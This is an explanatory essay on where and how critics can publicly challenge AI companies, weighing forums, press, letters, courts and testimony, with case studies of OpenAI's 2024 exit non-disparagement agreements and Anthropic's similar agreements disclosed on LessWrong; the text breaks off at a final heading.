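# Where to criticise AI companies: forum posts, the press, open letters, courts and legislatures

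## The venues, and how to tell whether one worked

Between 2023 and 2026, critics of AI companies posted on internet forums, talked to reporters, signed open letters, filed papers in court, wrote to state officials, resigned in public and testified to legislators. The companies they criticised included OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A venue is the place where a critic makes a criticism public or puts it on record. The target is the company, official or legislature whose conduct the critic wants to change.

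Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company knowing that it released a model without running a safety test it had promised in its published policy. She has no document to prove it, only her memory of a meeting and the names of the people in the room. She could post an anonymous account tonight. She could call a reporter, who will want a second source, or look for former colleagues willing to sign a letter with her. If somebody is already suing the company, she could try to put her account before the judge. She could also write to a state's attorney general, or wait for a legislative committee to invite her. Some of these choices rule out others. Once she has posted under her own name, she cannot go back to being anonymous, and a newspaper may lose interest in a story that is already out. The law protects her in only some of these venues.

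### What each venue is

A forum post is published without an editor on a site where readers can reply, such as LessWrong, which is popular with AI safety researchers. In a press investigation, reporters gather documents and accounts and publish what they can support. An open letter is a published statement with named signatories, addressed to a company, a government or the public. In a public resignation, someone announces that they are leaving and why, now usually on social media. An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer and supervises charities in that state, among other duties, so someone who writes to one is asking the office to use powers that the writer lacks. Testimony is evidence given to a legislative committee, sometimes under oath. An amicus brief is a filing by someone who is not a party to a lawsuit, meant to help the court decide.

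The table shows the usual pattern, though particular outlets, courts and committees differ from it. The times are rough estimates of how long it takes for the criticism to become public. Any action on it may come much later.

| Venue | Who reads it | Who must respond | Who checks the facts | Can the text change or disappear? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Forum members, sometimes company staff | Nobody | Commenters, after publication | The author can edit or delete it, and moderators can remove it; copies often survive | Hours |
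| Press investigation | The general public, officials, investors | Nobody, though reporters normally ask the company for comment | Reporters and editors, before publication | The outlet can correct it; full withdrawal is rare | Weeks to months |
| Open letter | The addressee, and whoever sees the press coverage | Nobody | The drafters, and any signatory who takes the trouble | The organisers control the page | Days to weeks |
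| Amicus brief | The judge, the parties, legal reporters | Nobody, and the judge may refuse the brief | The filer's lawyers; the parties may dispute it | It normally stays on the court's docket | Weeks, and only while a suit is under way |
| Letter to an attorney general | The office's staff, and the public if the writers release it | Nobody, though the office can open an inquiry | State investigators, if the office takes it up | The office keeps its copy | Days |
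| Public resignation | The person's followers, then the press | Nobody | Former colleagues and reporters, afterwards | The author can delete it; screenshots survive | Hours |
| Testimony | Committee members, their staff, the press | The witness faces questions; the company need not answer | Members and staff, by questioning | It enters the official record | Weeks to months, on the committee's calendar |

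The company doesn't have to answer the critic in any of the seven venues. It would have to answer if the engineer herself sued, but she would need to show a legal injury to herself, and a skipped test may not have injured her.

Outsiders also need a judge's permission to file a brief in a federal trial court, and two orders show how much depends on the judge. In *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Brief for Amici Curiae*, Phyllis Hamilton (2020), a judge in the district that covers San Francisco, wrote that there are no strict prerequisites. An outsider need only show that taking part would be useful to the court or otherwise desirable, and courts often welcome briefs on legal issues that reach beyond the parties, or from someone with unique information. No party objected, and she accepted the brief. In *Order Denying Motion to File Amicus Brief*, Allison Burroughs (2025) noted that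 the federal rules of civil procedure have no provision on amicus briefs, which leaves the matter to the judge's discretion. Where the parties have not jointly consented, she wrote, a court should be slow to accept a brief unless the outsider has a special interest or the existing lawyers may need help. She found neither and refused the brief. A critic of an AI company should expect the stricter approach, since the company will often be a party that has not consented.

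Even if the court accepted the engineer's brief, it would be a poor way to present what she knows. Law360's *Federal Judges Amici Invitation Is A Good Idea With Caveats* (2023), a legal commentary, argues that nobody should use amicus briefs to put facts or evidence before a trial court. The evidence there is not yet settled, as it is on appeal, and a brief could introduce claims that no witness has vouched for. Since all the engineer has to contribute is a fact, she should take part as a witness, if one side will call her. An amicus brief suits a group with an argument about what the law requires.

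*Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Allison Eid, 2026) explains that the appeal courts' written rule on amicus briefs requires a group filing one to name outsiders who helped pay for it, but not its own members. A proposed amendment would have made groups also name members who had joined within the past year and gave more than $100. The rule-makers withdrew the package containing that amendment in March 2026. In April the committee voted 5–1, with one abstention, to drop the requirement, partly because of concern that disclosure would deter contributors. For now, an employee who joins a group and helps pay for its brief can therefore stay unnamed in the filing.

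### Audience, permanence and credibility

People often speak of a "bigger" or "more serious" venue, which runs together three properties that come apart in practice.

Audience is who hears the criticism, not just how many people do. The two thousand readers of a forum thread may include the forty employees whose discontent would worry the company's management, while a front-page story may reach millions of people who have no influence over the company. Permanence is whether people will still be able to find the same words in five years. A social media thread can reach an enormous audience and be deleted by its author the next morning. A court filing may have only a dozen readers but still be available after the company has closed. Credibility is how far a sensible reader should shift towards believing the claim because of who made it and how.

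The engineer cannot get the most audience, permanence and credibility all at once. Posting tonight under a pseudonym is fast and may reach an audience, but the post will have little permanence and less credibility. Sworn testimony is permanent and credible, though its audience depends on who is watching the committee that day. Critics also combine venues, for instance by testifying first and then giving the transcript to reporters. The order matters because the earlier statement keeps its credibility when it reaches the later audience.

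### Why a costly statement is easier to believe

The engineer knows something that her readers don't, and they can imagine her inventing it out of a grudge, for a rival employer, or to get attention. The political science article *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the general problem that people with private information struggle to convey it believably when others can see a motive to misrepresent it.

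One way out is a costly signal, a statement that is more believable because making it falsely would cost the speaker a good deal. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, defined the term in a 2023 brief for promises and threats, where the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price for failing to follow through. It sorted the costs into four kinds. The brief had governments and companies in mind, but the kinds carry over to an employee fairly well:

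- Tying hands means committing oneself before an audience. The engineer does this when she signs her name to a dated claim that others can check.
- Sunk costs fall at the start whatever happens next, as when she gives up company shares in order to speak.
- Installment costs fall later and keep falling, such as months of questions from lawyers and investigators.
- Reducible costs fall at the start, but the sender can work them off. She loses a salary, then finds another job.

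Giving up shares shows that she cares about the matter, but an aggrieved person who was wrong about the test might give them up too. A checkable claim under her own name would harm her most if it were false, so it is better evidence of whether the test took place than giving up shares.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence as the earlier probability of the hypothesis, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Write it once for "the company skipped the test" and once for "the company ran the test", divide the first by the second, and the overall probability of the evidence cancels:

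odds after the claim = odds before the claim × (probability of the claim if the company skipped the test ÷ probability of the claim if it ran the test)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the company skipped the test, which is a probability of 10 per cent. Every number here is invented.

| How she makes the claim | Chance of hearing it if the company skipped the test | Chance of hearing it if it ran the test | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
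|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymously | 40% | 20% | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Under her own name | 20% | 2% | 10 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| Under oath | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 50 to 9 | 85% |

Both columns of percentages fall, because the risks of speaking deter honest people too. In this example, a true claim reaches the reader under oath only one time in twenty. The sworn version is persuasive because the risk deters people with false claims far more than people with true ones. If a venue deterred both equally, the ratio would stay the same, and the critic would have taken the risk without becoming more persuasive. When one person says the same thing three times, the reader can't multiply the three ratios, because the statements are not independent.

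The threat of a perjury charge deters lies but does much less to prevent honest mistakes. The engineer may have misunderstood the meeting, or another team may have run the test the week before. If such mistakes raise the 0.1 per cent in the last row to 1 per cent, the likelihood ratio drops to 5 and the probability to 36 per cent. Documents and second sources therefore matter even when everyone trusts the witness.

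Experiments in corporate auditing support the order of the first two rows, in which an anonymous claim persuades less than a named one. Hunton and Rose (2011) gave 83 experienced audit committee members an allegation of false financial reporting by executives, and varied whether it came through an anonymous channel. Participants found the anonymous version less credible and set aside fewer resources to investigate it. *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) found that chief audit executives also rated anonymous reports significantly less credible. The executives gave less credence to allegations that someone had exploited a serious weakness in the company's controls, but assigned more resources to them. Investigators will pursue a claim they doubt if it is serious enough, which helps a critic whose claim is grave and hard to prove.

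Anonymous critics may lose credibility largely because they don't answer questions. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* describes an online experiment in which investigators again trusted anonymous whistleblowers less than named ones when messages ran one way. When the two sides could write back and forth, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A difference may still exist, and results from simulated accounting fraud may not carry over to a forum thread about an AI model. Still, the experiment suggests that anonymous critics lose less credibility if they stay to answer questions on a forum or let a reporter call them back.

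### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond when they are dissatisfied with an organisation. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Customers exit by buying elsewhere and employees by resigning. Management can learn from exit that something is wrong, but needs voice to learn what it is, and voice takes effort. In a later essay, Hirschman wrote that he had treated exit as generally involving no sacrifice, except where people feel loyalty, and voice as requiring time, effort and even money. He now thought he had underrated voice, because the effort of speaking up can turn into a benefit. The original scheme doesn't fit AI employees well. They can lose a lot of money in unvested shares by leaving, and resigning with published reasons is both exit and voice. Leaving also weakens their later criticism,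 because what they know goes out of date.

### Judging whether a criticism worked

A company that changes course after being criticised may have done so for other reasons. Five questions help to show whether the criticism caused the change: what the critic demanded, what changed, when it changed, what reason the company gave, and which rival explanations (other possible causes) remain.

The demand comes first because without one there is nothing to check the outcome against. A post whose only message is that a company does not deserve trust sets no standard the company could meet. The 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is more specific. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted its core request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A reader can later check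 whether the government did this, though "support" could mean anything from a speech to a treaty.

Suppose the engineer demands that her old company run the missing test and publish the result, and three weeks later it does so, citing a scheduled review. The timing and the close match with her demand suggest that her post worked. But a new law might have set a reporting deadline for that month, a large customer might have insisted on the test, or the team responsible might have caught up with its backlog. A planning document for the test that predates her post would be strong evidence that she didn't cause the change. So would the publication of the same test that month by a competitor with no public critic. The company's own explanation is weak evidence, because managers may hide that they gave way for fear of inviting more pressure, or may thank their critics for a decision already made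 because it looks gracious.

The size of an effect needs a scale as well. Five grades cover most of what critics of AI companies have sought:

1. A reply: the target answers in public, even if only to deny the charge.
2. A practice reversed: the target stops or undoes something that it was already doing.
3. A plan changed: the target alters something that it had intended but not yet carried out.
4. A bill introduced: a legislator files a text that would require what the critic asked for.
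5. A law enacted: the text passes and binds the company.

The grades run from words to binding rules, but a higher grade doesn't always mean a better result. Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort and most bills fail, so getting one company to reverse a practice may do more good than a bill that never gets a vote. A criticism can also reach a high grade without reaching the lower ones, if the company never replies and the legislature acts anyway.

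### The cases nobody writes up

Well-known cases are a biased sample. Journalists and historians tend to write about criticism that got a result, and a post that drew four comments and no response from the company leaves little to describe. In an invented example, if 200 people criticise AI companies and 10 get a result, the success rate is 5 per cent. If all 10 successes and 10 of the 190 failures are written up, half the cases a reader sees will be successes.

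The distortion also differs between venues, which makes comparisons unreliable. A failed forum post stays on the forum, where researchers can count it. A refused amicus brief leaves a court order, as the one from Burroughs did. A story that a newspaper investigates and drops leaves no public trace, so press investigations look more effective than they are. Some successes are hidden too, since a company that fixes a problem after an internal complaint has no reason to announce it.

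Political scientists face the same problem when they ask whether campaigning changes policy. For his book on the US Congress, Paul Burstein drew policy proposals at random, so that neither pollsters nor interest groups nor his own judgement picked the cases. That would be hard to do for criticism of AI companies, because there is no complete list of criticisms to draw from. Broader research on policy gives reason to start from low expectations. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, brought together articles published between 2000 and 2020 in 68 political science and sociology journals. In those articles, neither public opinion nor advocacy influenced policy most of the time. According to the preprint, the articles contain almost no discussion of whether their findings generalise, and better measurement might yet reveal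 substantial effects. The preprint is also about governments, and a company with a few thousand employees and a reputation to protect may give way more easily than a legislature.

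## A press investigation: OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024

For about five years, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. It told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. In May 2024 Vox, a US news site, published two stories about the agreements, and OpenAI gave up the practice six days after the first.

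### From a forum comment to a reversal

OpenAI offered the agreement to Daniel Kokotajlo when he left in the spring of 2024, and he did not sign it. On LessWrong, a user called simeon_c suggested that people who fund AI safety work should compensate him for some of the equity he gave up. Kokotajlo replied that he had taken on no new obligations when he left, although the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still applied. He guessed that the equity was at least 85 per cent of what his family's net worth would have been had he kept it. He wrote that he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI later, but wasn't yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

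In mid-May, two leaders of OpenAI's safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike's first public explanation was only "I resigned", and people outside the company began to ask why former staff said so little. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper (2024) gave a reason in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*: the exit agreement, which she had seen, banned former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and made it a breach even to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

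Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X the next day. He wrote that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", that OpenAI had never used it, and that he should have known about it but had not. He added that his team had been fixing the paperwork for the past month or so, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him.

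On Wednesday 22 May Altman and two other executives took questions about the agreements at the company's weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Vox published its second story the same day, with documents that OpenAI's executives had signed. On Thursday 23 May OpenAI promised former employees, in a memo seen by CNBC, that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, and would not enforce the ban on criticism. Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024) reported that a former employee, Andrew Carr, had posted the full memo on X.

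### How the agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, or part-ownership of the company. Equity vests in stages, becoming the employee's own on dates set in the contract, and people in the technology industry see vested equity much like salary already paid. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so holders have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets them sell. One such deal valued OpenAI at $86 billion in February 2024, so even a tiny holding could be worth millions of dollars.

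An employee who left received a separation letter. Under its terms, anyone with vested equity had to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days in order to keep it. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue a former employer, and a new recruit who came across the phrase would have had little reason to worry about it. OpenAI's release went much further. The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes three of its clauses:

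- The employee promised not to make disparaging or defamatory statements about OpenAI to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation.
- The employee promised to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever".
- An employee who broke these promises became liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur.

The first clause listed disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, so it could cover a true statement that made the company look bad. But one signatory, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI testing organisation METR, commented under the post that she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable or factual criticism.

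In practice, the deadline was often much shorter than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find an employment lawyer and get advice on a contract that binds for life. One departing employee asked for another week, and an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

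Most people signed. When one man refused and took legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he could not take part in future tender offers, so he would have kept his shares but been unable to sell them. The company based its authority on the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed its equity. Those documents gave OpenAI discretion over who could sell in a tender offer and let it reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

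The exit agreement may have been legally weak. A contract normally needs consideration, where each side gives the other something of value. In return for lifelong silence, OpenAI let departing employees keep equity that had already vested. Barnes wrote that she had since received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But a former employee would have had to risk the equity and pay for a lawsuit to find out, and a threat that large can deter people for years without a court ever reviewing it.

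The secrecy clause also led people outside the company to misread former employees' silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of employees who leave unhappy would say so publicly if they were free to, and that nobody who leaves content would complain. If leavers are free to speak, an observer who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular leaver is unhappy should lower that to about 38 per cent after hearing nothing. If every leaver has signed a ban on criticism, both kinds stay silent, and the observer should remain at 50 per cent. Observers who didn't know about the ban would still have lowered their estimate, and would have thought better of OpenAI than the evidence justified.

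### What the newspaper added to the forum

Kokotajlo commented publicly before Vox published anything, and his comments were credible because he had given up so much to be free to speak. But other LessWrong users still had to guess what the contract said. One argued that he was probably describing unvested equity, which people lose whenever they quit, and that companies usually offer some extra severance pay for signing an exit agreement. This was a sensible description of normal practice, but OpenAI's terms turned out to be abnormal, and the user later corrected it. Another user correctly guessed that cashing out vested equity depended on signing, but was "really not confident".

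Piper could settle the matter because she had the contract. For the second story, Vox obtained hundreds of pages of documents and published the most important ones, so readers could check the wording. The documents also showed that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and the company's head of human resources had signed a separation letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement containing the ban, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023.

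Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman had known about the threat to equity. They are not quite proof, since chief executives don't always read the long papers that lawyers draft for them to sign. Kwon's signature is harder to explain this way, because it was on a letter to a departing employee that stated the 60-day condition in plain language. Altman may not have known the details, but others at the company must have, since its representatives were warning people by email about their equity.

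Former staff who had signed could not post any of this under their own names, because even mentioning the agreement would break it. Posting under pseudonyms would have made them less credible. A reporter can confirm who a source is, read what the source has brought, and publish it under her own name and her employer's. Most of the former employees in the two stories are unnamed. Unnamed sources can still be identified if they leak a letter that the company sent only to them.

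OpenAI did not reply to the first request for comment in time for publication. After the story appeared, a spokesperson told Piper in a statement that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources thought this was a new policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Vox later asked how documents Altman had signed came to include the clauses without his knowledge. It again got no direct answer, but it did get an apology from Kwon and a promise to release former staff from the ban.

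The story also reached OpenAI's current employees, who could make the most trouble for its management and could expect to face the same agreement when they left. Sources inside the company described a firestorm among them. A message that Kwon had sent to staff soon leaked to Vox, which included it in the second story. Some employees surely read LessWrong too, but managers can more easily ignore a forum thread in which commenters disagree about what a contract contains than the contract itself.

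### Why OpenAI gave way

This case is graded "practice reversed" on the five-grade scale. The company removed the ban from its standard exit agreements and released former employees from most of the promises they had already made.

Vox made no formal demand in its first story, though its objection was clear. In its second, it called on OpenAI to commit to letting people sell their equity even if they had refused to sign or had criticised the company. OpenAI replied that week that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. The complaint had not been about where people worked, so OpenAI did not clearly accept the most specific demand in the coverage that week.

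The order of events is the best evidence that the reporting caused what followed. Altman's apology of 18 May dealt with the threat to equity but left the bans on criticism in place for anyone who did not write to him. OpenAI released former staff more generally only after Vox had questioned the company about the signed documents. If it had already decided to do so, the apology would have been the natural time to announce it.

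OpenAI said it had begun the correction earlier. In the leaked message, Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month before. Lightcap was still signing exit documents with these terms on 29 April, which would be roughly a week after the catch, though "about a month" is too imprecise to prove much. OpenAI may well have been redrafting the terms for future leavers, but there is no sign that before 17 May it planned the much larger step of releasing hundreds of people from contracts they had already signed.

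OpenAI also had other problems at the time. Leike had said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, OpenAI had disbanded the team he helped to lead, and the actress Scarlett Johansson had accused it of imitating her voice in ChatGPT. Managers in that position have reason to end any dispute they can end easily, and nobody can say how long they would have kept the agreements without these other problems. The agreements' legal weakness would have made them even easier to give up, but it doesn't explain the timing, since they had been just as weak in 2019.

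Kokotajlo's contribution is harder to separate from Piper's. Because he refused to sign, she had a named former employee who could publicly confirm what he had given up by refusing. She could still have published with the same documents and only anonymous sources, but the story would have named no one who had faced the choice.

### Who was released

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees from these clauses. OpenAI's statement made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. The company did not publish a list of the people with such agreements.

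About a week later, the Canaries post asked former staff who were free to speak to say so. It counted more than 500 people who might have signed, but only five who had publicly reported a release. Piper replied in the comments that the release was wide. She had talked to about six former employees before the memo, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. She could see nothing they had in common that would have let the company single them out. Many others had since told her the same, and no one had reported being left out.

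The six cases are useful evidence that OpenAI released most of its former staff. If it had released only half of them, chosen at random, the chance that all six would be among them would be one in 64. If it had released 90 per cent, the chance would be about 53 per cent, so the six cases alone could not rule out several dozen people still being under the ban. The six were also not a random sample, because they were people willing to talk to a reporter. Piper's information and the company's statement together give the following picture.

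| Former staff | What OpenAI did | What stayed unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Signed after 2019, one-sided agreement | Emailed them a release | Whether an email was enough to change the contract |
| Signed before 2019 | Did not reliably email them, but released those who asked | How many knew that they could ask |
| Mutual agreement | Left the agreement in force | Who they were |
| Refused to sign | Promised not to cancel vested equity | Whether they could sell on the same terms as everyone else |

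The last row includes Kokotajlo. Under the memo's terms he kept his equity, but when he made his decision he expected to lose it.

The year 2019 matters because the ban on criticism was older than the threat to equity. The Canaries post dates the ban to 2017 at the latest, when OpenAI was a non-profit with no shares to give. One person who had worked there in 2017 said the memo emailed to him lifted the ban but did not mention the duty to keep the agreement secret, so he thought he could not tell anyone he was free. He asked the human resources department for permission and got it. Others may have had the same worry and not asked, which would help to explain why only five people had spoken up.

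The wording of the emails varied. OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release because it describes only present plans. Barnes pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, which left the legal force of an email uncertain. Insiders later took the question of OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

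Piper named Sutskever as one person with a mutual agreement and thought the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it, probably had one too. If so, the few people covered by the exception included some of those best placed to judge how OpenAI had been run. Anthropic turned out to have non-disparagement agreements of its own.

It is also uncertain how much more criticism the release made possible. Barnes said the ban had never much affected her decisions. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements, which the memo left in place, did more to keep people quiet, because they cover anything an employee learned at the company. Researchers also feared that a company they criticised would stop collaborating with them or make life harder for their friends who still worked there.

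### How typical this is

One well-known success is weak evidence of how often press coverage changes what companies do, but two studies from outside the AI industry cover larger sets of cases.

In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008) studied Russian companies from 1999 to 2002, when courts and regulators gave small shareholders little protection. They collected cases in which a company had violated investors' rights and checked whether it later reversed the violation. Companies were more likely to reverse violations that the British and American press had covered more.

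A correlation like this could arise without any influence from the press, for instance if newspapers prefer to cover the most outrageous violations and companies are more likely to back down over those anyway. To address this, the economists used the shareholdings of Hermitage, an investment fund that lobbied journalists to write about abuses at companies it had invested in. The fund's holdings at the start of the period helped to predict which violations the newspapers covered, but should have had little to do with how outrageous later violations were. Coverage predicted by these holdings still made reversal more likely. The method would mislead if Hermitage also put pressure on companies in other ways, such as by going to court. The economists attributed the effect partly to damage to the companies' reputation abroad and partly to regulators who felt forced to act.

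Brayden King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, examined which boycotts of US corporations between 1990 and 2005 led the company to concede. Boycotts that attracted more media attention were more likely to succeed, and companies whose reputation was already declining were more likely to give in. The second finding fits OpenAI well, since its reputation was already suffering in May 2024. King had no equivalent of the Hermitage holdings to separate cause from effect, so the link with media attention may instead reflect reporters choosing boycotts that already looked likely to succeed.

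Both studies support the idea that coverage helps, but most of the ways it helped were missing at OpenAI. Russian companies that wanted foreign capital had to care what readers of the British and American business press thought of them. A privately held AI company has no daily share price to fall, and it raises money from a small number of investors who can ask their questions in private. No regulator had forced OpenAI to act by 23 May. Boycotts depend on customers, and ChatGPT's users lost nothing through the exit agreements. The people with a grievance were OpenAI's staff, who were hard to replace and whom other AI companies wanted to hire.

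OpenAI's concession was also unusually small. A Russian company that reversed a violation might have to return something valuable to its shareholders, while OpenAI gave up a power that, by its own account, it had never used. A newspaper that wanted an AI company to postpone a profitable model would be asking for much more, so the six days of May 2024 are a poor guide to how long that would take. A postponement would at least be easier to check, because anyone can see whether a model has come out. Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had kept its word about the exit agreements only because some former employees chose to talk about their emails.

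## A forum thread: Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements on LessWrong, 2024

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had secret non-disparagement agreements, and the public learned about them from a comment on LessWrong. Around the start of July 2024, about six weeks after Vox's first story about OpenAI's agreements, Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign similar ones and keep them secret. Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, was relying on private information that he said he could not share. He said Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about the company or mention the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

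### The exchange

Habryka's first wording seemed to cover every employee. A current employee, who had reread their own contract and found nothing like this in it, asked what he meant. He answered that he meant at least one person, and edited the comment. Another reader pointed out that a current contract proved little, since OpenAI's staff hadn't seen their agreement until they left. Someone who had left Anthropic in June 2023 then wrote that the company had never offered them a non-disparagement agreement. One commenter said Anthropic should explain when it had used these agreements, release people from them if those uses were bad, and in any case stop making people keep them secret.

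Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied from a new, unverified account. On 4 July another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed on X that the reply was the company's official position. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said the company had since recognised that this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". LessWrong collects his side of the exchange under the title *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*.

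Most of the dispute that followed was over the word "unclear". Habryka replied that, as far as he could tell, calling the agreements unclear was a lie, because the ones he knew about plainly told people not to mention them. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022, confirmed that he had signed one. He said it very explicitly barred him from discussing its existence, though he thought McCandlish might not have known about it.

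McCandlish wrote in a second comment that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that everyone who had signed one could now talk about it, whatever the agreement said about secrecy. Habryka asked him to confirm outright that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign such agreements. LessWrong's page of McCandlish's comments shows only these two, and neither explicitly confirms it.

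After the thread began, Nanda asked Anthropic to release him from the non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses in his agreement, and it did. He then published the clauses, in which he and the company had each promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, with exceptions for reporting crimes and for whistleblowing that British law protects. Both sides had also promised to keep the agreement's "terms and existence" confidential. In return he had received a cash payment, and Anthropic had paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. After his release, he wrote that he was broadly a fan of the company. His main complaint was that it had become more willing to advance AI capabilities without explaining its reasons in public.

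### What Anthropic conceded

| Subject | What Anthropic said | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the agreements | It included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements by default | How many people had signed, and whether it had offered them to people who resigned |
| Secrecy | Some agreements had been unclear, and it did not deny having offered confidential ones | Whether it had expressly told people to hide them |
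| People who had signed | They could say so, and it would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns | Whether it would enforce them against other criticism |
| Future agreements | It was removing the terms from its standard agreements | Whether an individually negotiated agreement could still include them |
| Equity | It had never tied the agreements to vested equity | Nothing that the critics disputed |

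Nanda asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the agreements against criticism unrelated to safety. In response, Anthropic released him from his agreement entirely, and he noted that its position on other former employees remained unclear. OpenAI's release in May had covered all criticism, but it excluded mutual agreements like the one Nanda had with Anthropic.

The secrecy may have begun as legal boilerplate. One commenter had received two template severance letters for his own start-up, one from an investor and one from a law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. He explained that companies mostly want the confidentiality clause to stop other employees from learning how much severance someone got. The law firm's version covered the "terms and contents" of the letter, which leaves some doubt about whether a person may mention that the letter exists.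 If some of Anthropic's agreements used similar wording, "unclear" was a fair description of them, though not of Nanda's.

He also argued that an employee who turns down ordinary severance gives up a few weeks' or months' pay, while OpenAI had threatened shares that people had already earned. That is a good reason to judge Anthropic less harshly for the pressure it applied, but it does little to excuse the secrecy, which misleads outsiders just as much in either case.

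### How much the thread caused

Anthropic says it began removing the terms on 1 June, ten days after Vox's second story and about a month before Habryka's comment. If that date is right, the thread came too late to have prompted the removal, and this is the main reason to doubt that it changed the company's policy. The only evidence for the date is the company's word, but the account is plausible, because any AI company with similar clauses had good reason to review its contracts after watching OpenAI that May.

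The case that the thread prompted the disclosure is stronger. Anthropic had known for at least a month that the agreements conflicted with its mission but had not said so publicly. One commenter asked why it had waited until Habryka built up pressure instead of speaking when the OpenAI story broke. McCandlish never answered him. Anthropic may have meant to announce the change once the review was finished, and a company can reasonably want its new contracts ready first. But it could have told people like Nanda that they were free to speak before it redrafted anything, and he was released only because he asked after the thread had begun.

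On the five-grade scale, the thread certainly got a reply. It also probably reversed a practice, since people who had promised to hide their agreements could now mention them, and at least one got a full release. The reporting on OpenAI probably did more than the thread to change future contracts. Anthropic met the commenter's demand about secrecy and partly met the other two.

### Why a forum could do this

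Habryka's comment would have made a weak newspaper story. He offered no document or named source, and he refused to estimate how many people had signed the agreements or say whether his source had broken a contract by talking to him. His claim rested on his reputation with people who already knew him. On LessWrong, those people included current and former Anthropic staff. They could check the claim against their own paperwork and reply within hours, and the company had to assume its employees were reading.

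The evidence in the thread came after the accusation, whereas Vox had gathered its evidence first. Once Anthropic had given permission to mention the agreements, Nanda could publish the text of his, which settled whether at least one had been explicit. Habryka had objected to McCandlish's phrase "even in these narrow cases", arguing that a default term would have affected everyone who left. Another reader replied that companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss or lay off, and Habryka accepted that this made the phrase much more accurate.

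Follow-up questions also stay next to the answers. McCandlish had mentioned an anonymous line for reporting breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. When a reader asked how the line worked, an Anthropic employee explained that reports went by default to McCandlish, who was responsible for the policy, or else to the board, where Daniela Amodei handled them. A reader objected that someone with a concern about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have to take it to his sister. The employee agreed that this could be uncomfortable and said he would suggest adding another board member as an option. There is no record of whether Anthropic added one, but readers had needed only a few comments to find a flaw in an internal procedure that outsiders normally never see.

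### Collecting evidence from people who cannot speak

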